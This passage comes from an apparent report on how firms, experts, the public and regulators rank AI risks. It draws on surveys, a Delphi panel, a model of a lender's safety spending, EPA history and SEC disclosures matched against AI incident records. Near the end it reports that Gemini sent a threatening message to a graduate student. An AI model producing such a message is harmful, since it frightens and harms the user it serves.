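The design probably exaggerates this result. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves using the chatbot, which makes it less natural to think of users as the source of harm. The sample was also unusually familiar with AI. About 93% used at least one generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey. Only about 60 participants used no such tools. They raised concerns about data collection more often than users did, and Li and colleagues suggest that these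 concerns may be one reason some people avoid AI.

A company that listens only to users of its AI products may hear mostly about wrong and poor answers. Deployers rank inaccuracy first. The company is less likely to hear about harms to outsiders, such as an artist whose pictures went into the training data.

It is not clear whether using AI makes people less worried. In Li and colleagues' sample, people who used AI more viewed it more favorably. But the Pew Research Center found in 2026 that adults under 30, who are especially likely to use AI, were more likely than those over 50 to expect it to harm society (48% to 37%). People who like AI may choose to use it more, and young adults have other reasons to worry, such as finding a first job.

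People who don't use chatbots may still encounter AI. In the same Pew survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Many people may also not recognise AI when they encounter it. In 2024, McClain and colleagues found that 79% of experts thought people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of adults thought they did so themselves. 59% of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

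The refused loan applicant may use chatbots daily or never. None of these surveys reports separately on people who have had a loan, job or benefit decided by an AI system, so any ranking for that group has to be inferred from the views of the wider public. The wider public may think about such decisions less than someone who has just received one.

### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks by severity

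The experts in the Pew survey said how worried they were. Saeri and colleagues instead asked a different panel to estimate how much harm each risk would do, using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the organisers show panellists each other's answers and reasons without names, and panellists can revise their own. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a senior colleague.

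The study ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. It covered the 24 risk types in the MIT Repository, but each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. An expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would be predicting a mean severity of 3.15 and a 15% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

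The panel rated these five risks as the most severe.

| Risk | Mean severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
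| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception, hacking or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands.

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within this group means little. The mean also understates the difference between moderate and very large harms. Level three covers fewer than 100 casualties and level five more than a million deaths, but level five counts for less than twice as much. Unlike the expected losses in the lender example, mean severity does not multiply each probability by the full size of the harm. Two risks with the same mean can also have quite different chances of catastrophe.

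This may help explain why overreliance, people trusting AI more than they should, ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. A harm that is common but seldom catastrophic will score low on such a scale, even if many experts consider it important. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may pick familiar risks from outside their own field when they name their top concerns, or may care about harms that the scale doesn't capture.

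The panel's probabilities deserve more caution than its ranking. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 without new safeguards. But the panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking would still hold if everyone on the panel exaggerated by the same factor, but not if experts exaggerate most in their own fields, a danger that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

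The result also depends on which experts are asked. Only a quarter of the conference speakers and authors Pew surveyed were highly concerned about job loss. The Delphi panel estimated that, even with pragmatic safeguards, "inequality and unemployment" had an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe and environmental harm had a 12% chance. Only three other risks stayed above 10%, yet companies put job displacement and environmental impact near the bottom of their lists.

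A deployer still couldn't sensibly copy the panel's ranking into its budget, because the ranking shows where harm to society as a whole may be greatest, and a company's budget also depends on what the company can change. The lender can do almost nothing about a race between AI developers or a new biological weapon. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by deployers or users would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the most severe harms. They also did not ask which safeguards work or what those safeguards cost.

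### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The Delphi panel also rated seven kinds of organisation and person from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability meant how exposed they were to a risk and how badly it would hurt them. Responsibility combined their duty to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm.

The panel rated users and affected people as the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, but gave affected people only 2 to 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI models scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability and 4 to 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility across most risks. The panel rated deployers' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks.

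Saeri and colleagues call the result a case of moral hazard, in which those who could prevent a harm have too little reason to do so because others suffer it. They note that the same split exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients are the most vulnerable but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible. In those industries, compulsory standards and liability push those responsible to act, but for AI these are new or missing.

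Better evidence could settle disagreements on the vulnerability scale, because who is vulnerable is mostly a factual question. It may not settle disagreements about responsibility, which depend partly on values. Experts who agree on how a model contributed to an unfair loan refusal may still disagree on whether its developer or the lender should be held responsible.

The public's answers are similar. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 49% of participants mentioned government and regulators, 47% mentioned AI companies, and 12% mentioned users. But in the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

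### What officials expect, and what regulators' choices imply

There is much less evidence on how regulators themselves rank the risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of counties, cities and towns in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. These officials don't supervise companies, as regulators usually do. Most (57%) thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

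When asked about the years 2025 to 2050, 83% of respondents expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, 64% expected data to become less secure, 59% expected more political polarisation and 48% expected fewer jobs in their area. The question was whether each effect would happen, so the order reflects perceived likelihood. An official could be sure that surveillance will grow and still consider job losses more harmful.

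The officials' policy preferences follow a different order. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, followed by worker retraining at 76% and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair at 72%. Audits of hiring systems for bias had 52%. Retraining came second even though fewer than half of the officials expected AI to cut local jobs, perhaps because it is popular regardless of what happens to employment.

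The survey is also several years old, and opinion was changing quickly when it ended. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% before ChatGPT's release to 74% in the second round, after it.

Supervisors such as central banks and data protection authorities seldom publish a ranked list of AI risks, so outsiders have to infer one from their rules and the questions they ask. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. This could mean that legislators ranked harm to loan applicants above lenders' own losses, or only that they thought lenders already had enough reason to catch fraudsters. In the second case, the law targets the harms that companies have the least incentive to prevent, which may not be the largest ones.

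The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about bought-in systems and AI agents, which suggests an interest in dependence on suppliers and in human control. The questions don't show whether either regulator would rank those risks above unfair refusals, and a supervisor may ask about a subject because it knows little about it.

### Does the public misjudge risk?

A company that spends little on a risk the public fears may argue that the public is wrong. Scholars debated that argument long before AI, mainly over chemicals, pollution and nuclear power.

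The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that health and safety regulators need to understand how the public thinks about hazards, or well-intended policies may fail. His research found that people judge a technology's riskiness not only by how many deaths it causes but also by whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether it threatens future generations and how much dread it inspires. On this account, a layperson and an engineer can agree on the death toll and still reasonably disagree about how risky something is.

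In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's collected essays, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew nearly the opposite lesson from them. He described one of Slovic's studies, in which people were told how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated quiet ones such as asthma and diabetes. A main reason is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein concluded that these are plain errors of fact, and that sensible policy should usually follow the statistics.

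He also cites a comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the late 1980s. The public's greatest health worries included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, which the agency's experts did not rate as high risks. The experts rated indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as a high risk, but the public put it near the bottom.

Sunstein's critics replied that experts have biases and values too. A reviewer of his later book *Risk and Reason* objected that he must show both that the public is wrong and that the cost-benefit experts are right. Slovic, Dan Kahan and others argued in *Fear of Democracy* that people form views of risk that fit their cultural worldviews, and that this also helps explain why experts disagree with each other.

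The evidence on AI gives each side some support. Li and colleagues' participants mostly named failures they could see for themselves, as the availability heuristic would predict. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, half of employed Democrats but 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI. Political loyalties may contribute to that gap, but differences in occupation could also produce it. Democratic and Republican officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues expected broadly similar effects from AI and disagreed more about policy, which suggests that they differ more in their values than in their beliefs about the facts.

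The public's worry about AI does not seem to come from overestimating what it can do. Stanford HAI reports on a panel study that asked experts and the public to forecast AI's progress. On questions about AI's abilities, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

Sunstein's test also needs reliable statistics, which exist for deaths from diabetes but not for most AI harms. Nobody has a full count of the creditworthy applicants whom AI systems wrongly refused. Without one, nobody can show whether the public overestimates the problem or lenders underestimate it. The Delphi panel's estimates can't replace that count. The panel's severity scale covers damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy as well as deaths and financial losses, so these experts were using a broad idea of risk much like the one Slovic found among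 the public.

Some disagreements about how to rank risks don't come from factual errors. Publicizing a lending system's true error rate might change the ranking of someone who believed it refused nearly everybody, but it would not change the ranking of an applicant who thinks the lender owes her an explanation.

The public can influence budgets even when it is mistaken. The EPA found that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's worries more closely than its experts' rankings. Voters can press a government agency through their elected representatives, but the refused applicant has no vote over the lender's budget and may not even be a customer it could lose.

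## Why spending follows the losses a company expects to bear

Although the refused applicant has no vote over the lender's budget, she can affect it if refusing her costs the lender money. The usual economic explanation for neglected AI risks builds on that fact in four steps:

1. The company decides how much to spend on making its AI system safer.
2. It weighs the cost of each safeguard against the losses it expects to bear itself.
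3. Those losses make up most of the total harm for some risks and very little of it for others.
4. So the company spends too little on risks that mainly hurt other people, and its spending priorities differ from those that would do society the most good.

The internalised share of a harm is the fraction of its total cost that the company bears through lost sales, damages, fines or repairs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. For example, when people use an AI system to make sexual images of someone without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

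### Where the argument is open to objection

Companies do not fully control their safety budgets. A law can require a safeguard regardless of how much the company values it, and a business customer can require one in a contract. But most rules leave the company some choice about how to comply. That choice can matter a great deal, as it did with the lender that bought better records and kept refusing the same 200 people. Even a lender that controls its budget may be unable to buy the repair it wants, because the provider controls the model.

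Companies also give some weight to other people's losses, because managers have consciences. Few managers calculate expected losses for every risk. In the McKinsey survey, some organisations worked on physical safety without calling it relevant to them. The argument can allow for this, because a manager who counts part of other people's losses behaves as if the company bore more of them. Managers who misjudge how likely a harm is are harder to fit into the argument and need separate treatment.

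The share of the harm that a company bears is hard to measure. A company can lose more than the harm it caused when a trivial mistake becomes a scandal, and it may then spend too much on preventing a repeat. A firm with few assets, however, can't pay for all the damage it does. Calculating the share also requires putting a monetary value on all the harm, including things like an unexplained refusal. Nobody can do this exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough to tell a share of 90% from one of 5%.

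Even if the first three steps hold, the company's priorities need not be wrong. If it bore half of every harm, it could spend too little on every risk and still rank them sensibly. Even if it bore every loss in full, it would not necessarily spend the most on the largest risk, since some large risks are cheap to reduce. A risk is underweighted if the company spends less on it than it would if it bore the whole harm and knew the true probability.

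### A model of the spending decision

Suppose the imaginary lender faces two possible disasters next year, each with a 20% chance. In one, faulty scores lead it to approve a large batch of bad loans. In the other, the system turns away reliable applicants from one group for months before anyone notices. Both are much bigger than the small, steady number of wrong refusals in the earlier examples.

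For each risk, the lender chooses the spending x that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + s·H·p·exp(−x/c)

The first term is the money the company spends on prevention, and the second is the loss it still expects to bear. H is the total harm to everyone, s is the internalised share, and p is the probability before any spending. The constant c measures how costly the risk is to reduce. If c is $100,000, each additional $69,000 or so of spending halves the probability. The first halving takes it from 20% to 10% and the next only from 10% to 5%, so each further dollar reduces the probability by less.

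The lender should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when (s·H·p/c)·exp(−x/c) = 1, which gives:

x = c·ln(s·H·p/c)

If s·H·p is smaller than c, the formula gives a negative number and the lender spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Setting s to 1 gives the amount that would be best for society.

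| | Faulty output | Unfair refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm (H) | $2 million | $10 million |
| Internalised share (s) | 90% | 5% |
| Lender's expected loss with no spending | $360,000 | $100,000 |
| Everyone's expected loss with no spending | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| What the lender spends | $128,000 | $0 |
| What would be best for society | $139,000 | $300,000 |
| Probability after the lender's spending | 5.6% | 20% |
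| Probability after the best spending | 5% | 1% |

The lender's choice on faulty output costs society only about $600 more than the best choice would, counting both prevention and remaining harm. Its choice on unfair refusals costs society an extra $1.6 million.

As long as the lender spends something on a risk, its shortfall is c·ln(1/s), whatever the size or probability of the harm. For faulty output, that is about $11,000. For unfair refusals, however, the internalised share is exactly at the point where spending begins, so small increases have large effects. At 10%, the lender would spend $69,000 and the expected harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million. Raising the share from 50% to 100% would prevent only $100,000 of expected harm. Managers' concern for applicants could also raise spending substantially. If they counted each dollar that applicants lose as ten cents of their own,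 the effective share would be 14.5% and they would spend $106,000.

A company that spends little on preventing a harm may still bear the losses from it. If unfair refusals were so hard to prevent that c exceeded $2 million, even a lender that bore every loss would spend nothing. This may partly explain why companies act less often on explainability than on security.

The exponential curve is a convenient assumption, and the exact dollar figures depend on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead assumes that accidents become rarer as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with the scaling laws researchers have found for AI models. Under that assumption too, a deployer invests more when accidents cost it more, and invests nothing if the provider has already made the AI model safe enough for the deployer's purposes.

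### When the company also underestimates the risk

A company decides what to spend based on how likely it thinks a harm is. If the lender thinks the chance of faulty output is 10% when it is really 20%, it spends $59,000 instead of $128,000. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it spends nothing, even though it would bear 90% of the harm.

For unfair refusals, the lender may need both to learn the true risk and to bear more of the harm before it spends anything. Suppose it believes the chance is 5% and bears 5% of the harm. If it learns that the true chance is 20%, its expected loss rises to $100,000, but it still spends nothing because spending begins only above that level. The result is the same if it bears 20% of the harm but still believes the chance is 5%. If both change, its expected loss rises to $400,000 and it spends $139,000.

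An outsider who sees only the budget can't tell whether a company underestimates a risk or bears too little of the harm. A lender that knows the chance of harm is 20% and would bear 5% of it spends as much as one that would bear all of it but thinks the chance is 1%. To choose between better information and a larger fine, a regulator would need to see the company's internal risk estimates as well as its spending.

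### How reputation raises the company's share

A company can lose customers over a harm even if no court makes it pay. This happens only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the company, and customers care enough to leave. Wrong answers from a chatbot often meet all these conditions. A pattern of unfair loan refusals may meet none of them, because each applicant sees only their own letter and the lender's existing borrowers have lost nothing.

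Suppose the lender's 5% share excludes reputational losses. If newspapers exposed the unfair refusals, the lender would lose $800,000 in profit as customers left, but the chance of exposure is only 10%. The expected reputational loss is $80,000, which raises the internalised share to 5.8% and the lender's spending to about $15,000. If exposure were certain, the share would be 13% and the lender would spend $96,000. Information that reaches the public can therefore raise what a company pays for a harm, even if the company itself learns nothing new.

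The risk of reputational loss also gives a company a reason to hide harm. If a lender's model unfairly refuses some applicants, halving the chance of exposure reduces the lender's expected reputational loss as much as halving the chance of unfair refusals. Writing vaguer refusal letters, which make unfairness harder to detect, may be cheaper than building a better model.

### Quality for the marginal buyer

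Even when every victim is a customer, a company may undervalue safety because of how it sets prices. The economist Michael Spence analysed this problem in a 1975 paper on monopoly and product quality, which includes safety. A company that charges everyone the same price can't collect from each customer what an improvement is worth to them. It can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy, while society's gain depends on what it is worth to the average buyer.

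Say the lender has 10,000 account holders and is considering a privacy safeguard that costs $50,000 a year. The safeguard is worth $12 a year to the average customer, who has kept her salary and savings there for a decade, but only $3 to customers who are about to leave and have little data at stake. The lender can therefore raise its annual fee by only $3 without losing anyone. That would bring in $30,000, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the lender turns it down even though it is worth $120,000 a year to its customers.

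The error can also go the other way. If the customers most likely to leave are the ones most anxious about privacy, a monopolist will provide more protection than the average customer would want to pay for. A regulator can't tell which case applies from prices alone, because prices don't reflect how much the customers who would stay anyway value safety. Spence pointed out that to correct the problem, a regulator would need to know the average valuation, which is hard to find out.

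Few companies are monopolies. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) extended the analysis to markets with several competing firms and found that they can supply either too much quality or too little. If all customers value quality equally, a monopolist would supply the right amount, but competing firms supply too little when price cuts draw a larger share of their new customers from rivals than quality improvements do.

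None of these calculations includes the refused applicant. She pays no fee, so her view affects neither the marginal buyer's valuation nor the average valuation among buyers.

### Does competition make companies more careful?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work over time. Saeri and colleagues describe the same collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the full loss while the benefit goes to society at large. Experts on their panel named race pressure and the advantage of being first among the conditions that worsen the most severe risks.

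In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. One provider sells access to a language model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The language model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firms overinvest because each counts those sales as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when sales move between firms.

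But competition also reduces the firms' profits, and with them the return on a safer model, so stronger competition can lower the total that the provider and the firms invest in safety. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so investment above the level that is best for the industry may still be too low for the public.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different losses. Competition gives a firm more reason to prevent accidents it pays for, but less reason to accept a delay that mainly protects other people. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, where the warnings about races matter most.

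### The deployer who cannot repair the model

The lender may want a safer system but have no good way to get one. It can add manual checks, but it can't retrain the provider's model. Suppose this limitation raises its c for faulty output from $100,000 to $600,000. Its expected loss of $360,000 is now too small to justify any spending, even though it bears 90% of the harm.

The provider could still make the repair cheaply, but it doesn't lose money on the bad loans. It gains from a repair only if lenders will pay more for a better model. In Tsoy's model, the provider chooses its safety investment first and negotiates a fee with each firm after the money is spent. Each firm keeps part of the benefit, so the provider tends to invest too little. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more safety, but they don't achieve this by negotiating separately.

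If the provider collects half of what the lender saves, it treats $180,000 as its own expected loss and spends $59,000 on preventing faulty output, less than half of the ideal amount. In a larger market, where one repair works for ten identical lenders, the provider spends a larger share of the ideal amount, $289,000 out of $369,000. It would even spend $161,000 on preventing unfair refusals, which no single lender would pay to prevent, though the ideal is $530,000. These figures assume that lenders can tell when a model is safer. Most UK financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about the systems they buy, and a lender that can't verify an improvement has little reason to pay extra for it.

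The provider also affects deployers' cost of improving a model themselves, because it often charges them for fine-tuning, or further training on their own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that when policies increase price competition among deployers, the provider charges less for fine-tuning, which encourages deployers to improve their products. It also finds that when policies increase competition on quality, the provider charges more, which discourages those improvements.

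Rules that cover only deployers can reduce safety for similar reasons. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak safety standard for deployers alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both provider and deployer can leave both better off than no regulation would. Tsoy's model, which includes competing deployers and explicit bargaining over fees, does not produce this backfiring effect. Both papers are theoretical, and their disagreement is a reason to be careful about either prediction.

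### Do buyers already discipline companies?

Some people argue that companies bear a larger share of the losses they cause than critics assume, because customers leave companies that harm them and business buyers demand safe products from their suppliers. Tsoy's model supports part of this argument. The provider in the model never pays for an accident or suffers damage to its reputation, and it invests in safety only because it can charge higher fees for safer models.

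However, business buyers press a provider only about the losses that matter to them. The lender will press its provider about bad loans because it bears 90% of that harm. It has little reason to do the same about unfair refusals, since it bears only 5% of the harm they cause. If the provider collects half of what the lender saves by reducing unfair refusals, it gains 2.5% of the value of the harm avoided. More business buyers can make a repair worthwhile by spreading its cost, but neither they nor the provider bear the other 95% of the harm.

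Consumers have the same limitation. Because they mostly notice wrong answers, they probably press companies hardest where those companies already lose money.

A company can spend more on one risk than on any other and still give it too little weight. Market discipline should work better for cybersecurity than for most risks, because companies rank it near the top of their lists, business buyers ask about it, and a breach can stop a firm from working. Yet the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that private companies may rationally invest too little in it, because attacks also hurt others. In the lender's data breach, the firm would lose $5 million and its customers $4 million, so the firm's internalised share is 56%.

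A company chooses how widely to use AI as well as how much to spend on safeguards. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI systems become more useful as they grow more capable, but also more dangerous in a breach. When part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, the firm may deploy more AI than is best for society. The lender could spend a sensible amount on securing each system and still run too many of them.

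The company surveys fit this account but can't test it, because they don't report spending on each risk alongside the harm to outsiders. If such data showed that companies spend as much to prevent harm to outsiders as to prevent equally large and equally preventable harm to themselves, the argument would be much weaker.

### A public agency with the same problem

If profit were the only reason for neglecting large harms, a public agency with a duty to protect everyone should neglect them less. The EPA examined its own priorities in *Unfinished Business* (1987), which compared the risks that remained under existing controls. Lee Thomas, the agency's head, asked for the comparison, and about 75 of its managers and experts worked on it for nine months.

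The group divided the agency's possible work into 31 problem areas. It ranked them separately for cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems and "welfare" effects such as haze or corroded materials, and did not combine the four rankings. Morgenstern, who directed the office that ran the study, acknowledged in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) that much of the ranking rested on judgement because the data were so thin. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the group, compared its rankings with Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986, which covered 15 problems.

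| Problem | Remaining risk, according to the experts | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High | 1st of 15 |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | 6th |
| Pesticides on food | High on most measures | Low | 7th |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | 11th |
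| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | 15th |

As the table shows, EPA's effort followed the public's worries more closely than its experts' rankings. Morgenstern and Allen differ on one problem, accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Morgenstern listed them among the high-risk problems that received little effort, while Allen put them in the medium-to-low group.

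Much of the mismatch came from outside the agency. EPA administered nine major statutes, and Congress increasingly told it what to do and by when. According to Morgenstern, Congress held EPA accountable for every missed goal, even if the agency had been working on something more important. People living near a waste site were no more willing to accept that other sites came first. GAO, the US Congress's auditing body, also blamed the law, because each statute had its own standards and EPA had little freedom to move effort between them. The agency had no clear legal authority over indoor air pollution.

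EPA officials therefore had losses of their own to avoid, namely missed deadlines and angry petitioners, although they had no profit at stake. People complained when the agency neglected a waste site but rarely when it neglected the air inside their homes. The officials' position resembled the lender's, except that voters and legislators could penalize them for neglect.

The mismatch does not prove that EPA spent its money badly. The experts ranked the risks that remained after earlier work, so a problem could look small because the agency had already brought it under control, as with industrial pollution of rivers. Morgenstern thought this explanation fit hazardous waste less well, because the risks there seemed low even without a long history of spending. The group also did not estimate the cost of reducing each risk. Those costs matter because, in the spending model, a perfectly run budget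 leaves an expected loss of exactly c on every risk that receives any money. The largest remaining risks would then be the most expensive to reduce, and not necessarily neglected. Morgenstern strongly suspected that moving money to the neglected problems would do more good, since the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve the most, but EPA had not done the analysis.

Many people also worried about risks they didn't think threatened them personally. In the Roper polls, 76% ranked chemical waste disposal among the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. The experts had deliberately left out whether people choose a risk, can control it or bear a fair share of it. Allen argued that these things matter to the public, but he left open whether a government should spend where it would prevent the most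 harm or where people are most upset.

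## What incident records show about the risks companies leave out

Companies rarely publish what they spend on each AI risk, but many must tell investors which risks could hurt the business. Researchers have compared those warnings with records of harm that AI systems have caused. The comparison partly tests whether companies focus mainly on the losses they expect to bear themselves.

### Financial and impact materiality

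Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in regular public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. This test is called financial materiality. Under another test, impact materiality, a company should disclose a risk if it matters to the people the company affects, regardless of the financial effect on the company. The EU's sustainability reporting standards use both tests, an approach called "double materiality", but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

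Suppose the imaginary lender has shareholders and makes a profit of $4 million a year. A data breach would cost it $5 million, more than a year's profit, so investors would want to know about that risk. Its 200 wrong refusals cost it $60,000 a year, or 1.5% of its profit, and most investors could ignore them. Under impact materiality, the refusals would matter because each refused applicant loses $1,500.

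Defenders of financial materiality argue that serious harm to outsiders eventually reaches investors through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Critics reply that some harms never cost the company anything. The two sides disagree about the internalised share, meaning how much of the harm comes back to companies as a cost. SEC filings are useful evidence because if that share were large, most kinds of harm should turn up in them. The filings are also public, regular and compulsory, and a company can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. The SEC has declined to write special rules for AI, so the ordinary test of materiality decides which AI risks a company must include.

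### What the incident databases record

The number of recorded AI incidents depends heavily on who counts them. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. The AIAAIC Repository relies on volunteers and covers controversies over algorithms and automation as well as AI.

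The first two counts are rising steeply, but they can't show how much of the rise is due to more harm rather than more press interest. All three collections depend mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, so it is more likely to include a famous chatbot's offensive reply than a small lender's pattern of loan refusals.

Many records also don't identify a company. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three collections, they found that 43% of the incidents involved malicious use of AI, such as fraud or propaganda. For nearly half of those, the records didn't name any organisation that had supplied or used the system.

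The records can still show which harms outsiders consider serious. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranked harms from the AIAAIC Repository using severity judgements by outside annotators, and concluded that political and physical harms most urgently need mitigation. In the McKinsey survey, political stability and physical safety were the two risks that the fewest organisations considered relevant. The contrast is only suggestive, because *AI Harmonics* measured how closely the severity ratings for each harm cluster rather than the total damage.

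### Half of the incidents were of a type the company had not disclosed

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had told investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies, each involved in at least one incident. They then sorted both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the 24 risk types of the MIT Repository.

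For each incident, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk in its latest annual report or any quarterly reports since then. They then checked the next regular filing after the incident and any special filing in which the company reported the incident.

Most incidents dropped out at this stage because 6,771 of them involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, for example, is privately owned, though it is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Another 329 incidents lacked a suitable filing before or after the event, which left 1,901.

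In 845 of these cases (44.5%), the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. In 99 cases (5%) it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. In the other 950 cases (50%), it did not disclose the risk before or after the incident. This share depended strongly on the type of risk.

| Type of risk | Incidents where the company disclosed the type neither before nor after |
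|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons, false information, unreliable systems, devaluation of human work, security flaws, fraud | 30–42% |
| Privacy, employment, toxic content, discrimination, unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, power centralisation | 95–100% |

Allmendinger and colleagues also grouped some of the risk types. Companies had disclosed the relevant type in 67% of "system failures", which are incidents in which an AI system makes errors, malfunctions or comes under attack. They had done so in 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies left out the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society at large.

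This is roughly the order we would expect from the internalised share. The maker of a faulty product loses sales and pays for repairs. People can complain, sue or leave if a company violates their privacy or its system treats them unfairly, though many never do. When AI-made propaganda misleads an electorate, hardly anyone has a claim against the company that supplied the tool.

Companies left out the risk of AI scams in 42% of fraud incidents, even though such scams look like a commercial problem. In most of these incidents a third party misused the system, for instance to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The victims bear the loss, and the platform discloses the risk late or not at all.

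Amazon and Apple fit the prediction less well. When their AI systems injured workers or failed users, the companies had seldom disclosed that type of risk beforehand (in 8 of 150 incidents at Amazon and 12 of 72 at Apple), even though such failures hurt them too. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident listed no AI harms. This is probably because of the company's size. An accident that could ruin a small firm may be immaterial to Amazon's investors, so a large company can bear the whole cost of a harm and still have no duty to disclose it.

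Companies had previously disclosed the type of risk in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% of those where they just used it. A company in the lender's position may consider AI faults the supplier's responsibility, or cover them with a general warning about defective products. The evidence on companies that only use AI systems is limited, however, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents.

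### Alphabet's two incidents

The two Alphabet incidents of November 2024 show how the matching works. In one, Gemini sent a threatening message to a graduate student who had asked about the problems of ageing adults. Alphabet's January 2024 annual report had warned that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and several other problems, so Allmendinger and colleagues counted this type of risk as disclosed. In its next annual report, Alphabet added "violation of rights of publicity" to the list but left the warning about harmful content unchanged.

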